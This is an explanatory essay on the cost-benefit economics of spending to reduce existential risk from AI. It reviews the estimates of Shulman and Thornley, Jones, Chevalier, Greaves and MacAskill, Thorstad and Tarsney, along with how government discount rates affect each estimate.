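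The least supported assumption is that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. At $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, a $400 billion package would have to lower the risk by at least 0.062 points to justify its cost, or by 0.077 points if only Americans already alive count. The original figures therefore leave limited room for error.

Shulman and Thornley also check the result using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Some American health researchers judge treatments by whether they cost less than a fixed amount per QALY. At $100,000 per QALY, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $412 billion, and the 80% of that benefit that goes to Americans already alive is worth about $330 billion. That is less than $400 billion, though slightly more than the $319.6 billion total for the separate items in the package. At the older threshold of $50,000, which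 Shulman and Thornley consider out of date, even the full benefit falls to $206 billion, so the package would have to reduce risk by more to pass.

### The AI part on its own

About $300 billion of the $319.6 billion is for preventing pandemics, and most of those measures can be justified without predicting an unprecedented disaster. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the US at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly risk of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth 0.2% of $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost a year.

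The $10 billion for AI safety and governance is only about 3% of the cost. The whole package could therefore pass even if the AI spending achieved nothing, which is a reason to test that spending separately. On the harsh assumptions, 0.1 points of risk is worth $646 billion. Spending $10 billion is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least

0.1 points × $10 billion ÷ $646 billion ≈ 0.0015 points

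or about 15 in a million. Counting only Americans already alive raises this to 0.0019 points.

The share of the risk that $10 billion would have to remove depends on how large the risk is to begin with. Ord's estimate of 10% for the century is equivalent to 1.05% per decade, so the money would have to remove about 0.15% of that risk. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project estimated 0.12% by 2100, or about 0.016% per decade, so by their estimate it would have to remove about a tenth of the risk.

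Denkenberger and colleagues estimate how much each doubling of the field reduces the risk, which allows a rough comparison. Funders expect to spend about $1.85 billion in 2026, so an extra $1 billion a year for ten years is 62% of a doubling (log₂ of 2.85 ÷ 1.85). If each doubling removes 3% of the risk, their average, the extra money removes about 1.9%. Using Ord's estimate of the risk, that is a reduction of 0.0196 percentage points, nearly 13 times the threshold. If each doubling removes only 0.1%, the bottom of their range, the spending falls short of the threshold. Using the sceptics' estimate of the risk, it falls short across the whole range.

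### How Jones's model works

Jones asks how much a country should spend in total, whereas Shulman and Thornley ask whether one package is worth its price. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US lost nearly 4% of GDP because people limited economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He argues that if a 0.3% risk can justify a large sacrifice, a 1% risk from AI might too, though he doesn't claim that the amount lost in the pandemic was the right one.

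In the model, a typical person divides their income, y, between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period of several years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. More spending on safety means less to enjoy now but a better chance of being alive afterwards. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

where u(c) is the welfare from consumption during the period, δ(x) is the risk of extinction after spending x, V is the welfare from the rest of the person's life, and β discounts that later welfare. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

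u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the welfare lost by consuming one dollar less, and the right side is the welfare gained because that dollar makes survival slightly more likely. The person should spend more on safety if the right side is larger, and nothing if the left side is larger even when x is zero.

Jones also needs a risk function, which specifies how much safety the money buys:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

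Spending can't affect the first term. The second term shrinks towards zero as spending rises, and α controls how quickly. Jones chooses α by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent its whole GDP on safety for one year.

| Parameter | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Risk of extinction with no spending on safety | 1% | 0–2% |
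| φ | Share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| V | Value of an average American's remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| T | Years until the danger has passed | 10 | 5–20 |
| β | Weight on welfare one year later | 0.99 | Fixed |
| θ | How quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer | 2 | Fixed |
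| W_F | Value placed on future generations | 0 | Fixed |

The figure of 180 is the value of a statistical life, $10 million, divided by yearly consumption per person, about $56,000. In the baseline, spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending could bring it below 0.5%.

### What the model recommends

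With the baseline values, Jones finds that the US should spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one parameter at a time. The recommended share falls to 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It also falls to 12.5% if spending is more effective than in the baseline, because the country then needs to spend less. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the share to 29.5%.

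Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Recommended spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% of GDP, and recommended spending is zero in only 13% of runs.

Zero is the right answer in the model when, approximately,

ξ × T × WTP < 1

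WTP is the willingness to pay to remove all the removable risk, as a multiple of one year's GDP. Jones assumes the average American has 40 years left to live, or 30 after the ten-year period. This lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting. The removable risk is 0.5%, so WTP is 0.5% × 120 = 0.6. The condition then gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is well above 1. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3, and Jones says the country should spend nothing.

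### A problem with the units

Jones's own figures contradict the baseline recommendation to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. That spending would total 1.58 years' GDP and remove two thirds of the removable risk. Removing all of that risk would be worth only 0.6 of one year's GDP, so Americans would pay about four times what the extra safety is worth to them.

The cause seems to be a mismatch between years and decades. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' GDP, but it measures the value of life in single years of consumption. It credits the country with the safety that ten years of payments would buy and charges it for only one. Solving the model in these mixed units reproduces the published figure. If s is the share of GDP spent on safety, the baseline becomes

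e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

where 6.93 is 10 × ln 2, and 4.23 is 6.93 × 0.5% × 122, the more exact value of a remaining life in years of consumption. At s = 0.158, both sides are about 3.0. Measuring life in ten-year units as well turns the 4.23 into 0.423. The right side is then smaller than the left even at s = 0, so the best level of spending is zero.

In his August 2025 slides, Jones repeats that spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. GDP is about $85,000 per person, so this would cost $34 million per expected American life saved ($85,000 ÷ 0.25%), far more than the VSL.

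For a ten-year period, correcting the units has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The published answer for a 0.5% risk, 8.3% of GDP a year, is therefore the correct answer for a 5% risk, and 15.8% is the correct answer for a 10% risk. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4%. Hubinger's estimate for the decade, which is above 10%, would still justify spending at least 15.8%. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave a risk of 2.4% by 2100, even counting catastrophes that kill as few as a tenth of humanity, so their estimate would justify no spending.

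The simulations have the same problem. In consistent units, a run recommends some spending only if

−ln(1 − ξ) × φ × δ₀ × value of remaining life > 1

with the last factor discounted and measured in years of consumption. A rough calculation over Jones's ranges suggests that about one run in six meets this condition, instead of two in three. The average of 8.1% and the claim that most scenarios justify at least 1% of GDP are therefore unreliable.

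Jones's simplest argument doesn't depend on the faulty step. If a life is valued at $10 million, it is worth paying $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, or about 5% of GDP a year for 20 years. But this is the most that eliminating the risk could be worth, and Jones says the figure has to be multiplied by how effective the spending is.

### How much safety the first dollars buy

The corrected result is pessimistic mainly because the risk function makes safety so expensive. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is about 1.3% of annual US GDP, which is more than $31 trillion. In Jones's baseline, spending that amount lowers the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, about 22 times as much, although they can also count reductions in nuclear and pandemic risk.

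The answer also depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. In Jones's model, each dollar of the first few hundred billion buys almost as much safety as the one before. If returns were logarithmic, early dollars would achieve much more than later ones, and a government that expected this could reasonably spend several billion dollars a year but reject spending 1% of GDP. Jones's model is a poor guide to these smaller budgets because its estimate of what the first billion achieves depends on a single parameter, which was set by imagining what a whole year's GDP would achieve.

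Jones's slides describe spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, as "straightforward to justify". Over ten years that is $1 trillion. With lives valued at $7.5 million and discounted as in the model, the spending would have to lower the risk by about 0.043 percentage points, or 4% of a 1% risk, to be worth its cost. His baseline predicts only a quarter of that reduction. The full reduction is a plausible goal for someone who expects early spending to work well, but the model doesn't provide evidence that it would.

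The ranges in the simulations are also assumptions. Jones draws each value from a uniform distribution, so a risk of 1.9% is as likely as one of 0.1%, and any risk above 2% is impossible in the main version. The sceptics' 0.016% per decade falls in the bottom 1% of the range, so the simulations give their view almost no weight. The 65% is a share of the input combinations Jones chose to include, so it shouldn't be read as the probability that large spending is wise.

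It is also unclear what such a large budget would buy. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's account of the work, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year. That is about $155 million for each of the roughly 2,000 people in the field. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, contrasts this uncertainty with the pandemic, when the costs of protection were well defined. Lashkari also notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops. If safety requires slower progress, a safety budget does not include the cost of the slowdown.

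### Applying the VSL to a shared catastrophe

VSL estimates come from how people deal with small risks to themselves, often around 1 in 10,000 a year. Shulman and Thornley's reduction is of a similar size, lowering each American's risk by 0.055 percentage points over a decade, or about 1 in 18,000 a year. The 1% risk in Jones's example is 100 times as large as 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid the larger one, and almost nobody could pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk. The full model partly allows for this, because giving up another dollar hurts more as consumption falls.

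Small individual risks also leave the rest of society intact. Judith Chevalier, an economist who commented on Jones's paper, points out that he has to treat the loss of all human life as the sum of the losses of each individual life. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks at asteroids to see whether governments behave as if they agreed:

1. The yearly risk of an asteroid collision fatal to the US or a large part of it was about 2.4 in a million.
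2. American spending on planetary defence may have halved that risk, which over ten years is a cut of 12 in a million.
3. For 340 million Americans, this saves about 4,100 expected lives.
4. The programme cost about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life.

That is a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses. Chevalier calls the halving a guess. She also counts an asteroid that could destroy one American city as if it killed the whole population. If only the larger asteroids count, the risk is about 1.4 in a million a year, and the cost rises to $1.2 million per life. This is still well below the VSL, although the public supports the work. In a 2023 survey she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't do it.

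A low budget doesn't prove that people care less about extinction than about separate deaths. Chevalier suggests that people may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and this could be harder still for AI, where the probability itself is in dispute. A programme can also be cheap because the problem is easy to solve. If NASA could halve the risk for $3 billion, it had no reason to pay more for the same result, even if Americans would have been willing to. The comparison would show underspending only if more money could have bought further protection for less than the VSL per life saved.

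Other countries complicate the calculation further, because a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, whereas a safer car protects the people who buy it. Shulman and Thornley's 181,500 American lives are less than 4% of the 5 million expected lives that the same reduction in risk saves worldwide. A measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 points would fail their test for the US alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it spent. Each country would also be tempted to let the others pay. Chevalier warns that some might even develop AI more quickly while others restrain themselves.

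### Two different tests

The table compares three possible results if the US spends the $10 billion for AI. The value to Americans is based on Shulman and Thornley's harsh assumptions. The cost per life counts everyone saved, assuming a catastrophe would kill 5 billion people.

| Fall in the decade's risk | American lives saved | Lives saved worldwide | Value to Americans | Cost per life worldwide |
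|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 points | 2,800 | 77,000 | $10 billion | $129,000 |
| 0.0196 points | 36,000 | 980,000 | $127 billion | $10,200 |
| 0.044 points | 81,000 | 2.2 million | $287 billion | $4,500 |

In the first row, the programme just breaks even for Americans, and it costs about 29 times as much per life saved as GiveWell's charities. The second row uses Ord's risk and the 3% per doubling. The benefits to Americans would then be almost 13 times the cost, but each life saved would still cost more than twice as much as through GiveWell's charities. The programme matches the charities only in the third row, where it removes 4.2% of Ord's risk.

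The results differ because the two tests compare the spending with different alternatives. A cost-benefit analysis compares it with whatever else citizens would buy for themselves. At a VSL of $10 million, anything that saves an American for less than $10 million passes. Many measures that pass would save far fewer people than the same money spent on malaria medicine in Nigeria. Because the analysis gives no weight to a child in Nigeria, it can't show that AI safety is the cheapest way to save a life, which is the second test. Shulman and Thornley's whole package costs about $2.2 million per American life and $80,000 per life worldwide, so it easily passes the first test but clearly fails the second.

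The first test is often the relevant one for an official deciding how to spend American taxes. If Congress turned down the $10 billion, it probably wouldn't send the money to malaria charities instead. GiveWell's charities also couldn't use that much at today's prices, because another $1 billion a year would nearly double the money GiveWell directs. The official should instead compare AI safety with other federal spending that saves American lives, such as road safety. Shulman and Thornley argue that their package does better than much of that spending.

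A donor who pays for advocacy faces a mixture of the two. If a $5 million campaign raised the chance of the programme in the second row by one percentage point, it would save an expected 9,800 lives at about $510 each, much less than GiveWell's charities spend per life saved. But that figure counts only the donor's money. It leaves out an expected $100 million of public spending and the good that money would have done elsewhere.

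## How much larger is the estimate when future people count?

Most of the estimates so far count only people alive today. On the total view, the loss also includes everyone who would have been born later, and there could be so many of them that 8 billion deaths would hardly change the total. A long-term estimate uses the same formula as a near-term one, but with a much larger population.

### How many people might live in the future

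The number of future lives is the number of centuries humanity lasts multiplied by the number of people who live in each. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) collects benchmarks for both. It defends strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future.

Our species has survived natural dangers for over 200,000 years, which suggests that it would last at least another 87,000 years if nature were the only threat. Mammal species last on average between 0.5 and 6 million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. The United Nations projects a population of about 11 billion in 2100, and most estimates of how many people the planet can support in the long run are above 5 billion.

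Ten billion lives a century for a million years comes to 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gets the same number from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries. Lasting that long would mean 10¹⁷ lives, so the expected number is 10¹⁴.

The numbers become far larger if people settle other planets, or if conscious minds can run on computers. Greaves and MacAskill use six scenarios from the researcher Newberry:

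| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who holds the total view should above all maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In 2013 he estimated that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to 10¹⁶ lives of a century each, and that digital minds spread among the stars could live 10⁵² such lives.

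An expected number of future lives weights each scenario by its probability, so the largest scenario that the estimator takes at all seriously tends to determine the total. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives. Doubt about whether future people will exist has a much smaller effect, since even a 50% chance that nobody will live after us only halves the total.

Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, but they also try two lower ones. The first is 10¹⁸, the contribution from a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System. The second is 10¹⁴, which assumes no chance of space settlement or digital minds. Even that could be too high, because some writers expect the world's population to shrink after 2100. If the population stabilized at a tenth of the assumed level, the estimate would fall to 10¹³.

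### The AI calculation, with and without future people

Greaves and MacAskill apply these numbers to AI safety:

1. There is at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as human extinction. This is deliberately low, as they report that experts tend to say 1–10%.
2. Careful spending of $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of these catastrophes.
3. Removing 1% of a 0.1% risk is an absolute reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or 10 microdooms.

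Multiplying that reduction by each population gives the results below. The first three rows match the paper's figures per $100. The bottom row repeats the calculation for the 8 billion people now alive, assuming the catastrophe would kill all of them.

| People counted | Lives saved by $1 billion | Lives saved per $100 | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 10¹⁹ | 1 trillion | One ten-billionth of a dollar |
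| 10¹⁸ | 10 trillion | 1 million | $0.0001 |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 100 | $1 |
| 8 billion alive today | 80,000 | 0.008 | $12,500 |

The risk reduction is the same in every row. Counting 10¹⁴ future people makes the estimate 12,500 times larger, and counting 10²⁴ makes it 125 trillion times larger. Greaves and MacAskill compare their results with mosquito nets, which they assume save one life per $4,000 or so. Per dollar, AI safety work is expected to save about 4,000 times as many lives as nets if 10¹⁴ future people count, and about a third as many if only living people count.

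Accounting for when the catastrophe might happen widens the gap. If it is equally likely in any year of the century, an average of 32.5% of today's people would still be alive when it happened. The $1 billion would then save 26,000 of them, at about $38,000 each. The long-term estimate would stay almost the same, because a delay of a few decades barely matters to a future that lasts a million years.

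The 1% in the second step is a judgement for which Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge there is no hard quantitative evidence. It may also be out of date, because they wrote when the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it. If funders now spend $1.85 billion a year for ten years, another $1 billion is about 7.6% of a doubling. Denkenberger and colleagues use an average risk reduction of 3% per doubling, at which the extra $1 billion would remove about 0.23% of the risk instead of 1%. The cost per life would then rise from $12,500 to about $55,000 for living people, and from $1 to about $4.40 with 10¹⁴ future people.

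A near-term estimate is sensitive to such corrections and to the size of the risk. Using Ord's 10% instead of 0.1% would lower the estimate from $12,500 to $125 and reverse the comparison with global health charities. Counting 10¹⁴ future people makes the comparison much harder to reverse, because $1 billion would then need to remove only 0.0022 microdooms, rather than 28, to match GiveWell's charities.

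The conclusion can still fail on the lowest population estimate, 10¹⁴ future people. If the risk from AI were only 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it, $100 would save 0.001 lives, compared with 0.025 for nets. Greaves and MacAskill consider that combination unreasonable but admit that the question is contentious. In their other examples, $100 saves about 0.02 lives through pandemic prevention and 0.00003 through further asteroid detection, both fewer than nets save. For someone who rules out space settlement and digital minds, their case therefore rests mainly on AI, where the evidence about what money achieves is weakest.

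### A long future needs low risk in every century

Surviving this century gives people the chance to live in the next one, but they will face dangers of their own. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much this matters with a simple model, which he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

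v × (1 − r) ÷ r

which is four centuries' worth if the risk is 20% and 999 centuries' worth if it is 0.1%. Surviving the present century is worth v ÷ r, because humanity gets the value of this century as well as the expected value of those that follow. An action that lowers this century's risk by an absolute amount a is therefore worth

a × v ÷ r

The higher the risk in later centuries, the less the action is worth. With ten billion lives per century, Greaves and MacAskill's reduction of 0.001 points for $1 billion gives these results:

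| Risk in every century | Value of surviving this century | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Multiple of the 80,000 living people saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 500,000 | $2,000 | 6 |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 10 million | $100 | 125 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 100 million | $10 | 1,250 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 centuries | 1 billion | $1 | 12,500 |

In this model, the estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives requires existential risk to stay at 1 in 10,000 per century for an expected million years. Ord puts the total existential risk for this century at one in six. Someone who agrees with him can use 10¹⁴ only if they expect the risk to fall later by a factor of well over a thousand.

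The table holds the absolute reduction in risk constant, which may seem unfair to people who think the risk is high, since a large risk may be easier to cut by a given amount. Suppose instead that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, whatever its size. The reduction is then 0.01 × r, and multiplying it by v ÷ r gives 1% of one century's value, which is 100 million lives at $10 each for any level of risk. The near-term estimate does grow with the risk. Removing 1% of a 1% risk saves 800,000 living people, and removing 1% of a 20% risk saves 16 million. If later centuries will be as dangerous as this one, believing that AI is very dangerous therefore strengthens only the case based on people alive now, not the case based on the distant future.

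Thorstad also tries assumptions that favour reducing the risk. If the value of later centuries grows in proportion to time, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is worth half the value of the present century. If their value grows with the square of time, the same reduction is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. Even cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of the value of one century. These values are much higher when the risk is low. With quadratic growth and a risk of 0.2%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth almost 50,000 times the value of the present century.

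Even at a constant risk of 20%, saving a life through AI safety work still costs less in the table than saving one through GiveWell's charities. Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. He accepts that it may still be quite valuable, and that the benefits to people alive today could justify some efforts to reduce it.

### The time of perils

Many people who think the present risk is high believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which it has acquired the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. They expect that if humanity survives this period, the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.

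Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the astronomical estimates, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table shows how much the same 0.001-point reduction costs per life when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | $120 | $12 | $1.25 |
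| 10 centuries | $560 | $72 | $7 |
| 20 centuries | $1,600 | $520 | $67 |
| 50 centuries | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,900 |

If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, so how safe the world would be afterwards hardly matters.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a short dangerous period. Carl Sagan and Ord have suggested one of them, that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large fall in risk. For example, greater international unity would make governments care about the whole world instead of only their own citizens, but the problem would become at most 20 times as important to a country with 5% of the world's people, and less than seven times as important to India or China, which each have more than 15%.

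The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more precisely that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a society that allocates its resources well will spend more on safety until the risk is close to zero. Thorstad objects that his model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry people most come from new technology. Safety technology can also create risks, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. Countries may also spend far less on safety than they should, because each would prefer the others to pay.

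The remaining argument is that people on several planets would be harder to wipe out than people on one. This would protect them against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk for the century at only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would be beyond the reach of an AI system capable of controlling the Earth.

He leaves out the argument that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for instance by giving a single authority the means to prevent every later catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill think that a superintelligent system in control of civilisation could stay in control for as long as civilisation lasts. If so, getting AI right once might remove much of the later risk, and AI safety would be a better candidate for a high multiplier than work on asteroids or pandemics. But a bad system or a dictator could use the same power to make a terrible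 outcome permanent.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity either very likely or very unlikely to last a billion years. This uncertainty matters because long futures contribute most of the average, even when they are unlikely. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a 20% risk will continue forever, but sees a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after two centuries. Surviving this century is then worth about 85 centuries on average, and the $1 billion saves 8.5 million expected lives at about $118 each. Thorstad's argument has reduced the multiplier from 12,500 to about 106, but future people still account for most of the estimate.

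### Does the effect last?

Even if the future is long, an action today may have little influence on most of it. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney points out that even experts often forecast politics and economics very poorly, sometimes little better than chance, and that it is hard to find anyone in history who successfully predicted events centuries ahead. If someone tries to improve institutions for the next million years, later events may undo the improvement, or it may have happened anyway.

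Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce 10,000 QALYs. Work on reducing existential risk would make it slightly more likely that an intelligent civilisation still exists in 1,000 years. After that, "exogenous nullifying events" can make it irrelevant whether the work succeeded. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the work had saved, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could evolve or arrive from elsewhere and take its place.

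The benefit in each future year therefore has to be multiplied by the probability that no such event has happened yet. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what money achieves can serve as a rough illustration. It implies that $1 million removes 0.01 microdooms, which, with ten billion people alive, is worth 100 expected life-years for each year the effect lasts. To match the public health programmes, the effect has to last 100 years on average, which it would do if a nullifying event had a 1% chance each year. But if $1 million bought only a millionth of that reduction, the effect would have to last 100 million years.

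Tarsney builds one model in which humanity stays on Earth with a constant population, and another in which it spreads through space and the value of civilisation grows with the cube of time. In the simplest version of each, halving the yearly chance of a nullifying event doubles the total value in the Earth model but multiplies it by 16 in the space model, where the extra years are also the most valuable.

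He finds that the case for focusing on the far future looks robust if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits. Not everyone thinks such probabilities should guide decisions. Extinction is also a favourable case for long-lasting influence, because it is permanent. AI safety work that aims at better laws or company practices has a much weaker claim to affect the distant future unless it prevents extinction or some other permanent loss.

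### How much future people count

Tarsney assumes the total view, and Thorstad accepts it for the sake of argument. Someone with a person-affecting view can reject the multiplier, and for them the estimate for $1 billion stays at 80,000 lives. The phrase "lives saved" hides this disagreement because it covers both living people who survive and future people who come to exist.

Intermediate views give future people some weight without treating them as equal to the living:

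multiplier = 1 + weight × (future people ÷ people alive today)

At $12,500 per living person saved, AI safety work costs more than GiveWell's charities, which save a life for $4,500. With 10¹⁴ future people, the two would be equal if each future life had about 1/7,000 of the weight of a present one. With a constant 20% risk, there are only about six future lives for each present one, so the weight would have to be about 28%. Ethical views that seem similar can therefore produce very different multipliers, depending on how long the future is.

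Another option is to limit how many future people count. Posner doubled the number of deaths to allow for future lives. Jones considers one future generation, the same size as the present population. He gives a newborn's life twice the value of an average American's remaining life, so adding that generation triples the total. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, this lowers the cost per life from $12,500 to about $4,200, within the range of GiveWell's top charities. In Jones's spending model, with the units corrected, it lowers the risk at which spending becomes worthwhile from about 2.4% per decade to 0.8%. His baseline risk is 1%, so spending becomes worthwhile once the future generation counts.

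Caring about one's grandchildren's generation is far less controversial than caring about people living in the year one million. But it's hard to justify stopping at exactly one generation, because someone born in the second generation after ours would have as much claim to be counted as someone born in the first. Such a limit is more plausible as a description of what voters care about than as an ethical principle.

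Person-affecting views also have less effect on the multiplier when the catastrophe is not extinction. AI systems or a dictator might take permanent control while a very large population goes on living, and safety work could make those lives better without changing their number. Suppose that half of the 0.001-point reduction concerns such futures, and that each of 10¹⁴ people would otherwise have a life one-tenth worse. This part of the reduction is worth the equivalent of 50 million lives (0.0005% × 10¹⁴ × 0.1), at $20 each.

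Whether this fits a person-affecting view depends on how the view treats people whose identities aren't fixed. On a "wide" view, the two populations can be compared person by person even though they contain different people. On a "narrow" view, they are incomparable because a different history would lead to different births, so the multiplier stays at 1. Greaves and MacAskill reject narrow views for that reason. If AI systems made up most of the future population, the result would also depend on whether they could be conscious.

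### Whether future lives would be good

On the total view, extinction is terrible only if future lives are worth living on average. If future lives are on average as good as present ones, 10¹⁴ of them add 12,500 to the multiplier. If 60% are that good and 40% are as bad as the others are good, the average is a fifth as high and they add 2,500. If the average is below zero, future lives subtract from the value of preventing extinction, and an average of −1/12,500 of a good present life is enough to cancel the benefit to everyone alive today.

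The problem is worse for someone who counts future suffering but not future happiness. If 1% of 10¹⁴ future lives would be as bad as a good life is good, their suffering would be 125 times as large as the benefit of saving everyone alive today. Preventing extinction would then look harmful on the long-term estimate but beneficial on the near-term one.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that work on AI can be valuable even if the future is likely to be bad. If a long-lasting civilisation will exist anyway, preventing a cruel ruler or an AI system with the wrong goals from taking control of it makes it less bad. This argument supports work that improves the lives people would lead, but not work that only keeps humanity alive, so a donor who is unsure whether the future will be good needs to know which kind of work a project does.

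## How does discounting change each estimate?

Long-term estimates are enormous because they count a life in the year one million as much as a life today. Governments usually apply a discount rate, which gives a benefit less weight the later it comes. At 3% a year, £100 of benefit in 30 years counts as £41 today, and £100 in 300 years counts as little more than a penny. Whether such a rate should apply to lives depends on the reason for discounting.

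### Reasons to discount

One reason to discount is opportunity cost. If investments earn 2% a year above inflation, $1 million invested for 30 years becomes about $1.8 million, so a project that returns only $1.5 million by then is worse than waiting. This reasoning applies to money but not to life itself, because nobody can invest one year of life and get back two. It can still affect when a donor should give. Someone who can save a life for $4,500 now, and expects the price to stay the same, could invest the money and save two people in 35 years. That is a reason to compare giving now with giving later, but it doesn't make either of the later people worth half as much as the first. Waiting also works poorly against a catastrophe that might happen before the money is spent.

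Rising incomes are another reason to discount future money. An extra £100 means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and people in 2060 will probably be richer than people today. But a higher income doesn't make a year of life worth less to someone, and richer people will pay more to avoid a risk of death.

A future benefit may never arrive, which is a reason to discount lives as well as money. If humanity has a one in six chance of destroying itself this century, as Ord thinks, a life that would begin in 2126 should be discounted by one-sixth for this reason. Spread evenly over the century, this risk is equivalent to a discount rate of 0.18% a year. Thorstad's model already includes this risk, so adding it to the discount rate would count it twice.

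Pure time preference gives less weight to later welfare merely because it is later. Unlike the other reasons for discounting, it makes a future life worth less than a present one even if both are certain and equally happy.

### The rates that governments use

The UK Treasury's rules for judging public projects, known as the Green Book, combine these reasons in one formula:

discount rate = δ + μ × g + L

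Here δ is pure time preference (0.5%), g is the yearly growth of consumption per person (2%), μ is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer (1), and L is an allowance for catastrophe and other risks (1%). Together they give the 3.5% rate in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*. The Treasury leaves out the 2% for rising incomes when it discounts health, so its rate for health is 1.5%. NICE, which assesses medicines for the health service, has used 3.5% for health as well, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*.

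In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, the economists Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend a standard rate of 3%, including for health. They point out that L, currently 1% a year, mixes existential risk, individual mortality and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified amounts. If all of it were extinction risk, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out within a century. They would keep the 1%, but as an adjustment for projects that pay off mainly when the economy is doing well.

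Health would no longer have a special discount rate, but it would keep most of the advantage that rate gives it, because officials would convert health benefits into money and assume that the value of health rises each year. If that value rises by 2% a year, discounting the money at 3% is equivalent to discounting health itself at about 1%.

Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of only 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which protect society against severe disasters. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism, and a programme to prevent an AI catastrophe could plausibly qualify. With the value of health rising by 2% a year, life-years saved by such a programme would not be discounted in the first 30 years, and later ones would count for slightly more. In 2026 the Treasury announced that it would cut the standard rate to 3%, with full details due in the budget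 on 28 October, according to a report carried by WDEZ.

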